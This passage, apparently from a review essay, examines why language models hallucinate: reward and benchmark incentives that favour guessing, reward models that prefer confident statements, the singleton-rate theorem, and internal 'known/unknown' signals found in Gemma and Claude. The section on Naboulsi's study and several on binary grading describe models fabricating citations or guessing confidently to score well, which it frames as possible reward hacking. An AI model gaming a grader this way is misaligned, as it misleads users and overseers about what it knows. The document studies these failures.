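This is direct evidence that a training reward can determine whether a model guesses. It is weaker evidence that changing the reward is a good remedy, because the model learned to abstain on nearly everything instead of only on the problems it was likely to get wrong. In a run with a penalty 25% above break-even, the model still answered 94% of the problems, so it did not switch to abstaining exactly at the break-even point.

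Training seems to give models a habit of answering that new instructions do not easily change. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) told 11 leading models the penalty for a wrong answer, allowed them to abstain, and asked them to maximise their expected score. As the penalty rose from 1 to 100, abstention stayed near zero and the share of wrong answers hardly changed. When Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models on SimpleQA, the models did abstain more as the stated penalty rose. But with a penalty of three or nine points per error, all four still scored less than they would have by always abstaining.

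None of this shows that developers use binary rewards because of leaderboards. Binary rewards also avoid the noise of a learned judge, which was the reason Mellum2's developers gave for using them.

Kalai and colleagues write that developers optimise scores throughout development, including in their choice of data and algorithms, but they do not document any such choice, so this claim is an inference. They do show that a developer who ranks models by accuracy would have a reason to reject one simple remedy. They had four models answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. Accuracy fell for all four, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 49% to 36% for Grok 4. When each error lost one point, abstaining raised all four scores, with Grok 4's going from 0.02 to 0.21 points per question.

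The claim about releases is also an inference. Model cards show which scores companies publicise, but not how much those scores count when a company chooses between two versions. OpenAI's own example is evidence against the claim, since the company released gpt-5-thinking-mini although it was less accurate than o4-mini on SimpleQA. Vempala called the work "entirely theoretical" in a talk on the OpenAI preprint, before the *Nature* experiments. Those experiments measure how models respond to different scoring, but not how developers respond to it.

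### Why the guesses sound confident

Binary grading can explain why a model answers, but not why it sounds sure. A grader that checks only the date gives "1952" and "possibly 1952" the same score, even though only the first counts as a hallucination if the date is wrong. Preference training is a more likely source of the confident tone.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) counted phrases that strengthen a claim, such as "I'm certain", and phrases that weaken it, such as "I think". Base models and instruction-tuned models used more weakening phrases, while models trained with RLHF used more strengthening ones. The study also examined the human judgments from which reward models learn to predict what people prefer. The raters disliked expressions of uncertainty but did not favor expressions of certainty, which were slightly more common in the answers they rejected. The reward-model results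 were similar, with plain statements scoring 4.03 on average, strengthened statements 0.82, and weakened statements even lower. Hallucinations are typically plain statements, the style that scored highest.

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that every reward model it tested preferred responses with high stated confidence, some much more strongly than others. It also found that models trained with RLHF overstated their confidence on all five datasets it examined.

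More recent work has found the same bias. According to *One Bias After Another* (2026), an unbiased reward model should score a direct correct answer highest, followed by a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and a direct wrong answer. All the reward models in the study scored direct wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones. Their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer contained a hedge. A correction described in the paper significantly reduced the bias in every model.

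It is harder to show that such preferences cause models to invent things. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, looked for evidence in made-up references. Reward hacking means scoring well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse on the goal itself. A fake citation fits this definition because it looks as good as a real one to a rater who does not check it.

Naboulsi put 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine to 12 versions of open models from different stages of training. Fabrication rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after post-training. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the post-trained models but not in the base models, a difference of 47.8 percentage points. A scoring model that Naboulsi trained only on surface features of citations preferred the post-trained output 86% of the time because it contained more citations,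 and a careless rater might well do the same.

But one of the study's main predictions failed. Naboulsi expected that if rewards had taught the models to fabricate, the increase would be largest where fabrication was most tempting, and it was not. The models could also have produced the other results simply by following an instruction to supply citations. Naboulsi concludes "possibly, but not proven", and says that proof would require an experiment that changes the reward during training. *Honesty Is a Race* did that for abstention on mathematics problems, but nobody has yet done it for citations.

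### Objections and replies

One objection is that developers can reward abstention however leaderboards score it. A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *paper close reading why language models hallucinate*, examines the preprint's abstract and introduction. It asks why developers could not train a model to guess only on multiple-choice tests. It also asks why the leading closed models hallucinate less than before even though their benchmark scores keep rising. When its author tried the preprint's birthday question on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, both abstained. DeepSeek's model still invented dates, but it stopped when the prompt allowed it to say it didn't know.

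The post's second question is a serious problem for any claim that benchmarks force developers to build models that guess. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models already rank giving no answer above giving a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues accept that hallucination has fallen substantially since early models. They reply, in effect, that reducing it further lowers accuracy, and OpenAI adds that one good hallucination test has little effect against hundreds that reward guessing. On this account, the incentive slows progress, which is a weaker claim than the preprint's abstract suggests but a more plausible one.

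The *Nature* article proposes something similar to guessing only on tests. Each question would state how it is scored, so that a model can guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when they do. GPT-5-mini's results on SimpleQA show that a model can adjust this way.

The post's author also suspects that many hallucinations come from graders who do not know the right answer and reward a convincing falsehood. The formal argument leaves this out because it assumes a grader that never makes mistakes, though the OpenAI preprint acknowledges that language models used as judges sometimes mark long, wrong answers as correct. The omission matters for the remedy because a penalty for errors works only if the grader notices them.

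Feedback from human raters could also be less harmful than the evidence on their preferences suggests. Hörner and Onuchic (2026), in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, analyse a judge who compares two systems' answers to the same question and rewards one of them. Only one of the systems has the relevant information. The true answer is a number between −1 and 1, and the judge has an estimate of it that is accurate to within some margin e. The judge picks the answer that is consistent with this estimate, or the more extreme answer if both are.

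Without that last rule, the uninformed system would do best by giving safe answers near the middle. With it, the informed system does best by answering truthfully, and the judge picks it with probability 1 − e/2 + e²/6, which is about 91% if e is 0.2 and 67% if e is 1.

This result protects true answers but does not eliminate hallucinations, because the uninformed system still makes up plausible answers and, in the theory, cannot say "I don't know". Hörner and Onuchic also say that their theory applies mainly to systems with different sources of information, whereas preference training often compares two answers from the same model. For the result to apply, real raters would also have to favour the less expected of two plausible answers, and the studies of their preferences give no sign that they do.

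Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the incentive explanation altogether. They argue that a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, must always produce another token, so it can only guess, and rewards have no alternative to favour. But "I don't know" is also a series of tokens, and models do produce it. They anticipate this objection and reply that abstention is just another learned phrase, which a model has no internal basis for using at the right time.

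The SimpleQA results count against them. Without special instructions, GPT-5-mini answered 36.8% of the questions, and 43% of those answers were right. When instructed to guess, it answered another 61.7% of the questions, but the share of all questions it got right rose by only 5.8 percentage points, which means about 9% of the additional answers were right. It had therefore mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong.

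Ackermann and Emanuilov have better evidence that outside checks work. Their "Licensing Oracle" checks a model's claims against a structured body of facts and forces the model to abstain if they fail. They report that it prevented every false answer in their tests. The OpenAI preprint had already used a similar idea to argue that hallucination is avoidable. It described a system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know".

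The incentive explanation is weakest on how hallucination begins. Base models invent facts before they are trained on ratings or rewards, so binary grading cannot be the original cause. Kalai and colleagues agree and attribute the origin to next-word training. They still call hallucination as a whole "an incentive problem", which groups next-word training with test scoring, although the two are very different. Developers could change how they score tests without retraining any model, but the pressure from next-word prediction would remain.

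## Would error-free training text be enough?

Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model trained on text with no false statements would still state falsehoods if it imitates the text closely and the text omits facts that can't be predicted from patterns.

No proof can show that every model errs, because some models do not. Horokh and Rizzo (2026), in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture Kalai gave at MIT, describe a model that answers "I don't know" to everything and another that has learned the source of its training text perfectly. The OpenAI preprint adds a model that recites training documents at random. None of these models ever states a falsehood. But the models that only abstain or recite predict new text badly, and learning the source perfectly would take an impossibly large corpus. The theorem matters for models that learn from a finite corpus and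 predict new text fairly well.

### The "Is it valid?" problem

The proof compares writing true statements with a task that seems easier, judging whether a given statement is true, which Kalai and colleagues call the "Is it valid?" problem. They start with a finite set of plausible statements, V valid and E false, and treat the corpus as a sample from a larger source that contains only valid ones. A classifier then has to label each item in a test as valid or false. Half of the items are valid statements, drawn in the same proportions as in the source, and half are false statements, all equally likely. The classifier's misclassification rate is the share of items it gets wrong, which would be 50% for random guessing.

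Any language model can serve as a classifier because it gives every statement a probability. If the probability is above 1/E, the classifier labels the statement valid, and otherwise false. The theorem then holds for any model and any error-free source:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

The error rate here is the probability that a statement the model generates is false. V/E is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with birthdays, where each true date has 364 false alternatives. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the 1/E threshold and the share of the source that does. A developer can estimate δ by sampling from the model and the source.

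In a simple example, one person's birthday is missing from the corpus, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier labels them all false. It is right about every false date and wrong about the true one, which makes up half the test, so the misclassification rate is 50%. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The theorem therefore guarantees an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73%.

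### Why the bound holds

The proof deals separately with the classifier's mistakes above and below the threshold.

Above the threshold of 1/E, the misclassified statements are the false ones. Each makes up 1/(2E) of the test, because the E false statements share half of it equally. The model generates each misclassified statement with a probability of more than 1/E, so these statements add at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the misclassification rate.

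Below it, the mistakes are valid statements to which the model gives a probability of 1/E or less. Suppose they make up a share m of the source.

1. They make up m/2 of the test, so they add m to twice the misclassification rate.
2. By the definition of δ, the model puts a total probability of at least m − δ on statements below the threshold.
3. At most V of those statements are valid, and each has a probability of at most 1/E, so valid statements account for no more than V/E of this total.
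4. The remainder, at least m − δ − V/E, falls on false statements.

Adding the two parts gives the theorem. For example, if a fifth of the source consists of true statements that the model cannot identify, about a fifth of a calibrated model's output will still be statements of that kind, and nearly all of them will be false.

The same proof works for answers to questions. V/E then becomes the largest number of valid answers to any question divided by the smallest number of false answers to any question. The proof also doesn't depend on models producing one word at a time. The OpenAI preprint points out that people speak one word at a time too, and attributes the errors to fitting a model to the distribution of text.

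### Why next-word training keeps δ small

The theorem guarantees errors only if δ is small, and next-word training tends to make it small. Training minimises a loss, the average of −log(probability) that the model gives to text from the source. Let A be the set of statements above the threshold, q(A) the share of the model's output that falls in A, and p(A) the share of the source that does. Now multiply the model's probability for every statement in A by 1 + a, and rescale so that all the probabilities still add up to 1. As Horokh and Rizzo show, the loss changes by

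log(1 + a × q(A)) − p(A) × log(1 + a)

The slope of this expression at a = 0 is q(A) − p(A), and the size of that difference is δ. If 70% of the model's output but only 60% of the source falls in A, the slope is 0.1, and slightly lowering the probabilities the model gives to outputs in A will reduce the loss. When δ is large, training should therefore find this easy improvement, assuming that the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment and that training gets close to a minimum.

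*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) also offers some evidence from real models. It reports that base models are "remarkably calibrated" about the meaning of their answers, though they are trained only on tokens, and explains this by a similar link between calibration and low loss. It used only four datasets and a different measure of calibration, so it supports a small δ only indirectly. Reinforcement learning can also undo this calibration, so the theorem applies much less well to finished chatbots.

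A model can have a small δ without knowing anything, since one that gives every statement the same probability has a δ of zero. δ also differs from calibration in the usual sense, which compares a model's confidence with how often it is right. A model that has memorised every birthday in its corpus and says "I don't know" about everyone else's is perfectly honest about its uncertainty. But if birthdays missing from the corpus make up 20% of the source, its δ is about 20%, because the source gives dates where the model abstains. That is just enough to cancel the errors the theorem would otherwise guarantee. The theorem therefore shows a conflict between truth and imitating how often the source makes specific claims, not between truth and honesty about uncertainty.

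### Facts that no pattern predicts

The bound is useful only where the misclassification rate must be high. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn from examples, so a good classifier makes few mistakes about it. Some facts follow no such pattern. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the example of the year *The Shining* was published. No rule determines that year, so a model has to learn it through repetition.

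Kalai and colleagues represent such arbitrary facts as questions. Each question has one correct answer, chosen at random from a list, independently of the other answers. The source sometimes gives that answer and sometimes says "I don't know", which also counts as valid.

If the corpus never gives the answer to a question, training cannot depend on what the answer is. The proof by Kalai and colleagues therefore treats the answer as if it were drawn at random after training. If a classifier accepts 100 of the 365 possible dates for a person's birthday, it will reject the true date with probability 265/365 and accept a randomly chosen false one with probability 100/365. These two probabilities average exactly one half, however many dates the classifier accepts, so no training method can do better than a coin toss on these questions. From this, the first theorem derives an error rate close to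 the share of the source made up of answers that the corpus lacks.

Nobody can observe that share directly, but Alan Turing devised a way to estimate it, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. The estimate is the share of the sample made up of singletons, items that appear exactly once. If you remove one item from the sample and treat it as the next to arrive, it counts as new only if it appears nowhere else in the sample. If 200 of 1,000 birthday notices are about people no other notice mentions, the next notice has about a 20% chance of being about someone new.

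The singleton rate matters because it indicates how many birthdays are missing from the corpus. The model may well have memorised a birthday that appeared only once, so the singletons themselves are not the facts it must get wrong.

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, connected this estimate to hallucination. Their main example is a post about someone eating a tuna sandwich at a named restaurant last Tuesday. If half of such posts appear only once in the training text, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it describes. Their theorem covers text that a model generates without a prompt, and does not consider abstention. With 99% probability, it puts the hallucination rate at no less than

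singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents. It assumes that all claims missing from the corpus are equally likely to be true. People with regular habits violate this, and Kalai and Vempala expect that models might invent fewer lunches if many people ate predictably. The third term is tiny for lunches, since there are vastly more false combinations of person, food and place than true ones. For birthdays it is 300/364, or 82%, so the theorem guarantees nothing unless the singleton rate is higher still.

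The newer theorem deals with questions and abstentions, and works for birthdays. With N training examples, and at least E false answers to each question, it gives with 99% probability

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Kalai and colleagues also describe a perfectly calibrated learner whose error rate is at most about the singleton rate plus 13/√N, so the lower bound cannot be raised by much.

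"Why Language Models Hallucinate" illustrates the theorem with an example in which 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, so a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. This bound leaves out the correction terms, which are large for smaller corpora. The table gives the full calculation for a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration.

| Training examples about birthdays | Error rate that no calibrated model can beat | Error rate that one calibrated learner will not exceed |
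|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | No guarantee | 24.1% |
| 1 million | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 18.0% | 20.1% |

At a million examples, the term 2/E subtracts only half a percentage point. The other 11.8 points allow for unrepresentative samples, and this allowance shrinks as the corpus grows. Even with unlimited examples, the guaranteed minimum would be about 19.5%, so "at least 20%" slightly overstates it but is a reasonable approximation for very large corpora.

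The 20% is an illustration, not a measurement of any real corpus. The error rate is also an average that weights each question by how often it comes up in the source. Users who ask mainly about obscure people would see more errors than average, and users who ask about celebrities would see fewer.

### Adding "I don't know" to the text

A model could still hallucinate even if its training text had no errors and included abstentions. The theorem by Kalai and colleagues allows for a source with any number of abstentions. If the calibrated learner in their proof has seen a question answered, it gives the memorised answer as often as the source does. If it has not, it abstains as often as the source does and otherwise picks an answer at random, because it has learned from the text how often to abstain but not to abstain when it lacks the answer.

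Suppose a developer has a million birthday examples with a singleton rate of 20%, and adds a million examples that answer the same kinds of question with "I don't know". The corpus doubles in size but the number of singletons stays the same, so the singleton rate falls to 10%, and the model's error rate falls to about 10% too. But the model now abstains on half of all questions, including half of those it could answer, and about 20% of the answers it does give are still false.

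Replacing each one-off fact (a singleton) in the source with "I don't know" would help more, because the model would then have few unseen answers to imitate. But an obituary writer knows the birth date and has no reason to write "I don't know." A developer who made the replacement would be deleting true information, and would have to know in advance which facts the model would fail to learn.

### Testing the prediction

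*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, by Miranda Miao and Michael Kearns, is the first experimental test of how singletons (also called "monofacts"), calibration and hallucination are related. Kalai and Vempala reviewed the paper.

Miao and Kearns began with bigram models, which predict each item in a sequence from the one before it. These are far simpler than modern language models and need so little compute that thousands can be trained. Each training statement listed an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year from the film database IMDb. They varied how often each statement was repeated, trained each model on 10,000 statements, and had it generate 10,000 more. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

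A slope of one half can be consistent with a theorem in which hallucination rises point for point with the singleton rate, because the theorem subtracts miscalibration, which also rose. Miao and Kearns found that the exact relationship varied considerably with model type and size, so their results support the direction of the effect more than any particular formula.

They then kept the singleton rate fixed and deliberately miscalibrated the models by counting some training statements twice. Doing this to 312 statements, about 6% of the training set, halved hallucination in some cases. The benefit disappeared when they counted every statement twice, because the relative frequencies were then the same as before.

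For a more realistic test, Miao and Kearns fine-tuned four older neural models, two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, on made-up biographies with seven details such as birth date, college and employer. The singleton rate ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%, and training sets with fewer singletons again led to less hallucination. The reduction of up to 40% from repeating examples came from the small version of T5, trained on data with a singleton rate of 27.65%. In the last third of training, they repeated 5% of the biographies ten times each. The model's accuracy when asked for a particular detail stayed about the same, whereas without the repetition it would have kept improving slowly.

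The 40% reduction may not carry over to current chatbots, most of which share GPT-2's basic design rather than T5's. In the GPT-2 models, repetition at the start of training reduced hallucination by only 8–10%, repetition late in training made it worse, and repetition at both points had no benefit.

The repetition also probably did not make the models more honest. Miao and Kearns think it made them overconfident about the repeated facts, so they generated those facts more often and wrote less often about subjects they had barely learned. They warn that such a model might bring up the repeated facts where they do not belong. They measured hallucination in freely generated text, where a model can keep to safer subjects, but a user who asks for a particular person's birthday sets the subject.

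### What better text can still do

The theorem implies that cleaning the training text can't eliminate hallucination, at least in calibrated base models, but better text could still reduce it considerably. The theorem assumes error-free text, and Kalai and colleagues expect more hallucination when the text contains errors. The misconceptions that *TruthfulQA* measures would add to the errors that the theorem guarantees.

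Coverage matters even more, since the guaranteed errors come from facts that the corpus lacks. Most country capitals appear many times in any large corpus, so their singleton rate is close to zero. The theorem therefore does not imply that models must make errors about them, and models rarely do. This counts against Musk's plan to delete errors but supports his plan to add missing information.

But a larger corpus will not necessarily have a lower singleton rate. New documents repeat some facts that had appeared only once, but they also add new facts that appear nowhere else. Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of data, a constant fraction of items appears exactly once, however large the dataset grows. Minutes of local meetings, for instance, contain many details that nobody else records.

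Duplicating every document would reduce the singleton rate to zero, but the corpus would still lack the same facts. The theorem would no longer apply, because it assumes that training examples are independent draws from the source. A low singleton rate is a good sign only when the repetitions come from separate mentions of a fact. Extra copies did work in Miao and Kearns's experiments, but they worked by changing the model's calibration.

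The theorem also doesn't explain why models have often invented references to books and articles, one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. These works usually appear many times in a large corpus, because their authors list them on web pages and CVs and other authors cite them. Kalai and Vempala observe that this is true even of papers nobody cites, so references should have a low singleton rate.

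Kalai and colleagues attribute this to poor models, which represent some kinds of information badly however good the text is. They argue that a database of titles built from the same training text would be more reliable than a neural network. Their theorem covers this cause too, since a model that cannot represent a distinction will misclassify statements that depend on it. Their example is an old type of model that predicts each word from the previous two. It cannot determine whether "completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind", because the "she" or "he" comes too early in the sentence. If both are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time. Reducing these errors would take a better model rather than better text. Similarly, DeepSeek-V3 fails to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", but DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, counts them reliably by spelling the word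 out.

This is a plausible but untested explanation for invented references. It fits Hron and colleagues' finding that models need to be unusually large to reproduce nearly all the facts in their training data. It fits less well with Naboulsi's experiment, in which base models fabricated few citations and post-trained models fabricated many. If the main cause were the way networks store titles, the base models should have fabricated many too.

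### Is hallucination inevitable?

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala say explicitly that, despite the title, their result does not mean hallucination is permanent, because post-training can reduce it, though with some loss of calibration.

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) make the stronger claim in their paper's title, *Hallucination is Inevitable*. They define a world in which every input has exactly one correct output, and count any other output as a hallucination. Their proof uses diagonalisation. They list all the models in some class and all the possible inputs, then define the correct output for the first input as something other than what the first model produces, the correct output for the second as something other than what the second model produces, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong about at least one input. With a variation on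 this construction, each model is wrong about infinitely many.

The proof is valid, but it has little bearing on chatbots. It defines the correct answers as whatever the models do not output, so it gives no reason to expect errors about birthdays or court cases. It also allows only one correct output for each input, so "I don't know" normally counts as a hallucination. Xu and colleagues concede in their discussion that a model may decline any number of questions, and that a model that never answers would not hallucinate. They maintain that a model that answers any question outside its training data will hallucinate in some possible world, but that world need not be the actual one. They also accept that their main theorem does not apply to models that can consult outside sources of knowledge.

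The OpenAI preprint describes a system that answers questions from a database and a calculator, and abstains on everything else. The system is very limited, but it is useful and never hallucinates, which is enough to refute the general claim that hallucination is inevitable.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) object on different grounds in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. An infinite set of inputs can have a tiny total probability, so a model could be wrong about infinitely many questions and still almost never be wrong in practice. They prove that enough good training data, with a suitable algorithm, can bring the probability of hallucination arbitrarily close to zero. This is compatible with the singleton theorem, because with enough text almost every answer that matters will have appeared. But the proof only shows what is possible in principle, and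 a developer whose corpus lacks most people's birthdays is far from having enough data.

A model that is allowed to abstain can avoid errors, but there is a limit to how much it can answer without making any. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, considers yes-or-no questions about whether a statement follows from the axioms of a mathematical theory. For sufficiently rich theories, no program can say yes to every provable statement and no to every refutable one, even if it may abstain on all the rest. A program that never errs must therefore abstain on some questions that have a definite answer. Simpler theories, such as arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, do not have this limit. Imamura stresses that this is a worst-case result and does not predict how often real models hallucinate.

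But giving up calibration alone is not enough to prevent hallucination. In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) attribute the unavoidable hallucination in Kalai and Vempala's setting to "innovation", the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. Because the training data is all true, a model with no innovation cannot hallucinate. But a model with some innovation will hallucinate with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated, and more training data alone does not change this.

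That conclusion depends on an assumption they share with Kalai and Vempala, that nothing distinguishes unseen truths from unseen falsehoods. The assumption is reasonable for birthdays but not for arithmetic, where a model can work out a sum it has never seen. For arbitrary facts like birthdays, a model can avoid hallucination only by abstaining when it has not learned the answer, so it needs some way of recognising which questions its training did not cover.

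## Can a model tell what it does not know?

Changing the rewards can make a model abstain more often, but it will abstain on the right questions only if something in the model differs between the answers it gets right and those it gets wrong. Under a heavy penalty, the small model in *Honesty Is a Race* learned to abstain on nearly everything, including problems it had reliably solved.

If models have a good internal signal of what they know, better incentives could remove many hallucinations without teaching the models any new facts. If the signal is poor, adding knowledge, the remedy that follows from the data explanation, looks better.

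### Discrimination and the criterion

Signal detection theory, which comes from the study of human perception, separates discrimination, the quality of a signal, from the criterion, which for a model is how confident it must be before it answers. Cacioli (2026) notes in *LLMs as Signal Detectors* that changing the payoffs in experiments on people moves the criterion but not discrimination. A test that penalises errors changes the payoffs, so by itself it should make a model more reluctant to answer but no better at separating what it knows from what it doesn't.

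Two hypothetical models would each get 60 of 100 questions right if they answered them all. Both have three levels of confidence, but one model's confidence is a good signal of whether its answer is right, while the other's is a poor one.

| The model answers | Good signal | Poor signal |
|---|---|---|
| Every question | 60 right, 40 wrong | 60 right, 40 wrong |
| Only with medium or high confidence | 57 right, 8 wrong | 50 right, 20 wrong |
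| Only with high confidence | 48 right, 2 wrong | 32 right, 8 wrong |

The strictest criterion removes 38 errors and 12 correct answers with the good signal, and 32 errors and 28 correct answers with the poor one. If each error loses a point, both models score highest by answering only when their confidence is medium or high, but the model with the good signal scores 49 points and the other scores 30. The model with the poor signal cannot make up the difference by choosing another criterion, even if its confidence is perfectly calibrated.

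The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random confidence gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The good signal in the table has an AUROC of 0.93 and the poor one 0.72. The AUROC is also the area under a curve that plots the share of right answers that pass the criterion against the share of wrong answers that pass it, as the criterion varies (*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, 2026).

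### Asking a model about its own answers

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic base models with up to 52 billion parameters. They had a model answer a question, showed it the answer, and asked whether that answer was true or false. They used the probability it gave to "true" as the measure of its confidence.

Without worked examples in the prompt, this probability was usually close to 50% and badly calibrated. Twenty examples improved it, mainly by correcting the calibration. On tasks with short answers, it also helped to show the model several of its own answers to the same question before it judged one of them. The answers the largest model rated as probably true were then right much more often than its answers overall.

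Models of every size could judge a smaller model's answers more easily than a larger one's. This suggests that self-checking has a limit, because the errors a capable model still makes look plausible.

The team also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. For each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers from the model and trained an added output to predict the share that were correct. They then tested the predictions on other kinds of questions, and repeated the experiment after training on four tasks instead of one. The Brier scores in the table reflect both discrimination and calibration, and always predicting 50% would score 0.25.

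| Test questions | AUROC after training on trivia | AUROC after training on four tasks | Brier score after training on trivia | Brier score after training on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Completing a passage | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
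| Grade-school mathematics (in neither training set) | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The predictions were good on new trivia questions but much weaker on most other tasks until the model had trained on those tasks too. On passages, the model trained on trivia gave low confidence to almost everything, so its predictions were worse than assigning 50% every time. A developer who teaches a model to abstain on trivia therefore can't assume it will abstain sensibly on other tasks.

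A model's predictions of whether it will answer correctly might reflect how hard a question is for any model, rather than what the model itself has learned. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability with different pretraining text, and each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's. The effect was small, so general difficulty probably explains much of the predictions' accuracy. Estimating general difficulty still helps a model decide when to abstain, since most models get questions about obscure facts wrong.

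When the researchers replaced one option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", even the largest model chose it too rarely, and examples in the prompt did not help. Choosing "none of the above" is similar to abstaining because it rejects every specific answer offered. These were base models, so rewards in post-training cannot have caused the bias.

### Comparing repeated answers

A model with no idea of someone's birthday will tend to give a different date each time. Farquhar and colleagues turned this into a measure called semantic entropy:

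1. Ask the model the same question ten times.
2. Use a language model to group the answers by meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer.
3. Estimate the probability p of each meaning, in the simplest version from the share of answers in each group.
4. Add up −p × log(p) over the groups.

If all ten answers agree, the entropy is 0. If six share one meaning, three share another and one differs from the rest, it is 0.90 (using natural logarithms). If all ten differ, it is 2.30. The method does not need to be trained on examples of right and wrong answers.

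The team tested semantic entropy on six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, real search queries and arithmetic word problems. Its average AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.70 for the true-or-false method of Kadavath and colleagues and 0.69 for entropy computed from the exact wording. Semantic entropy also did better than self-checking on 150 claims from biographies that GPT-4 wrote about little-known people.

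Some false alarms came from how the method grouped answers. When a model gave a television service's launch date sometimes as "1998" and sometimes as "1 October 1998", the method treated them as conflicting.

An AUROC of 0.79 suggests that many of these models' errors were arbitrary, and therefore that the models' probabilities contained information about which answers might be wrong. But a model that answers once does not have the other nine answers to compare. Rewarding abstention can teach a model to use this information only if some of it is present inside the model while it produces a single answer.

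### Signals inside the model

Researchers use probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to look for signs that an answer will be wrong. Farquhar and colleagues used one for comparison, which predicted from the model's final internal state whether its answer would be right. Its average AUROC was 0.69, and it did worse on kinds of questions it had not been trained on. They trained it on only 400 examples per dataset, so a probe trained on more examples might do better.

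Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found a more specific signal in Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and called a subject known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, to look for features that were active for only one of the two groups.

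One feature was active mainly on known subjects of all four types, and another mainly on unknown ones. The "unknown" feature responded to "Wilson Brown", an invented player, and to "20 Angry Men", but not to LeBron James or *12 Angry Men*. It was also more active on the titles of 283 songs released after the models were trained.

The features affect whether the model answers or abstains. On samples of 100 questions about unknown subjects, strengthening the "unknown" feature made the smaller Gemma chat model abstain almost every time. Removing the feature from the model's weights made it abstain much less often. Strengthening the "known" feature could make the model invent facts about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1.

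Ferrando and colleagues found these features with a tool trained on the base model, yet the same features controlled whether the chat model declined to answer. Pretraining apparently produced a signal of familiarity, and post-training then connected it to "I don't know". This supports the incentive explanation, because it means later training can use a signal the model already has.

Anthropic researchers described a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. They built a more readable approximation of the model out of separate features and traced which features raised or lowered the probability of each word. Features that make replies like "I can't answer" more likely were active by default whenever the model was talking to a user. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model activated features for familiar subjects, which suppressed these refusal features, and it answered "Basketball".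 For an unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin, the refusal features stayed active and the model declined to answer. When the researchers strengthened the "familiar" features, the model named a sport for Batkin too, and on some settings that sport was chess.

The mechanism can also fail. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one that he did not write. His name had weakly activated the "familiar" features, and when researchers suppressed them, the model abstained. A model can recognise a name without knowing the fact the user wants. This may partly explain why models invent references, since an author can be well known even when most of their titles are not.

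The experiments on Claude covered only a handful of prompts, too few to estimate a success rate. The researchers also had to change the features by much more than their normal activity to get these effects, and strengthening the "unfamiliar name" features was not enough to make the model decline to answer about Jordan. They had probably found only part of the mechanism.

### The cost in correct answers

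Yona and colleagues accept that models contain signals like these but doubt that the signals are good enough. In the studies they reviewed, the signals' AUROC on realistic factual questions was mostly between 0.70 and 0.85, whatever the method.

To show the effect of weak discrimination between right and wrong answers, the researchers simulated 25,000 answers from a model that is wrong 25% of the time. They drew confidence scores for right and wrong answers from two overlapping distributions, then adjusted the scores to be almost perfectly calibrated, so that poor calibration would not explain the results. The scores had an AUROC of 0.71. To cut errors from 25% of all questions to 5%, the model had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. It would then answer about 36% of all questions correctly and 5% wrongly, and abstain on the remaining 59%. About one in eight of the answers it still gave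 would be false.

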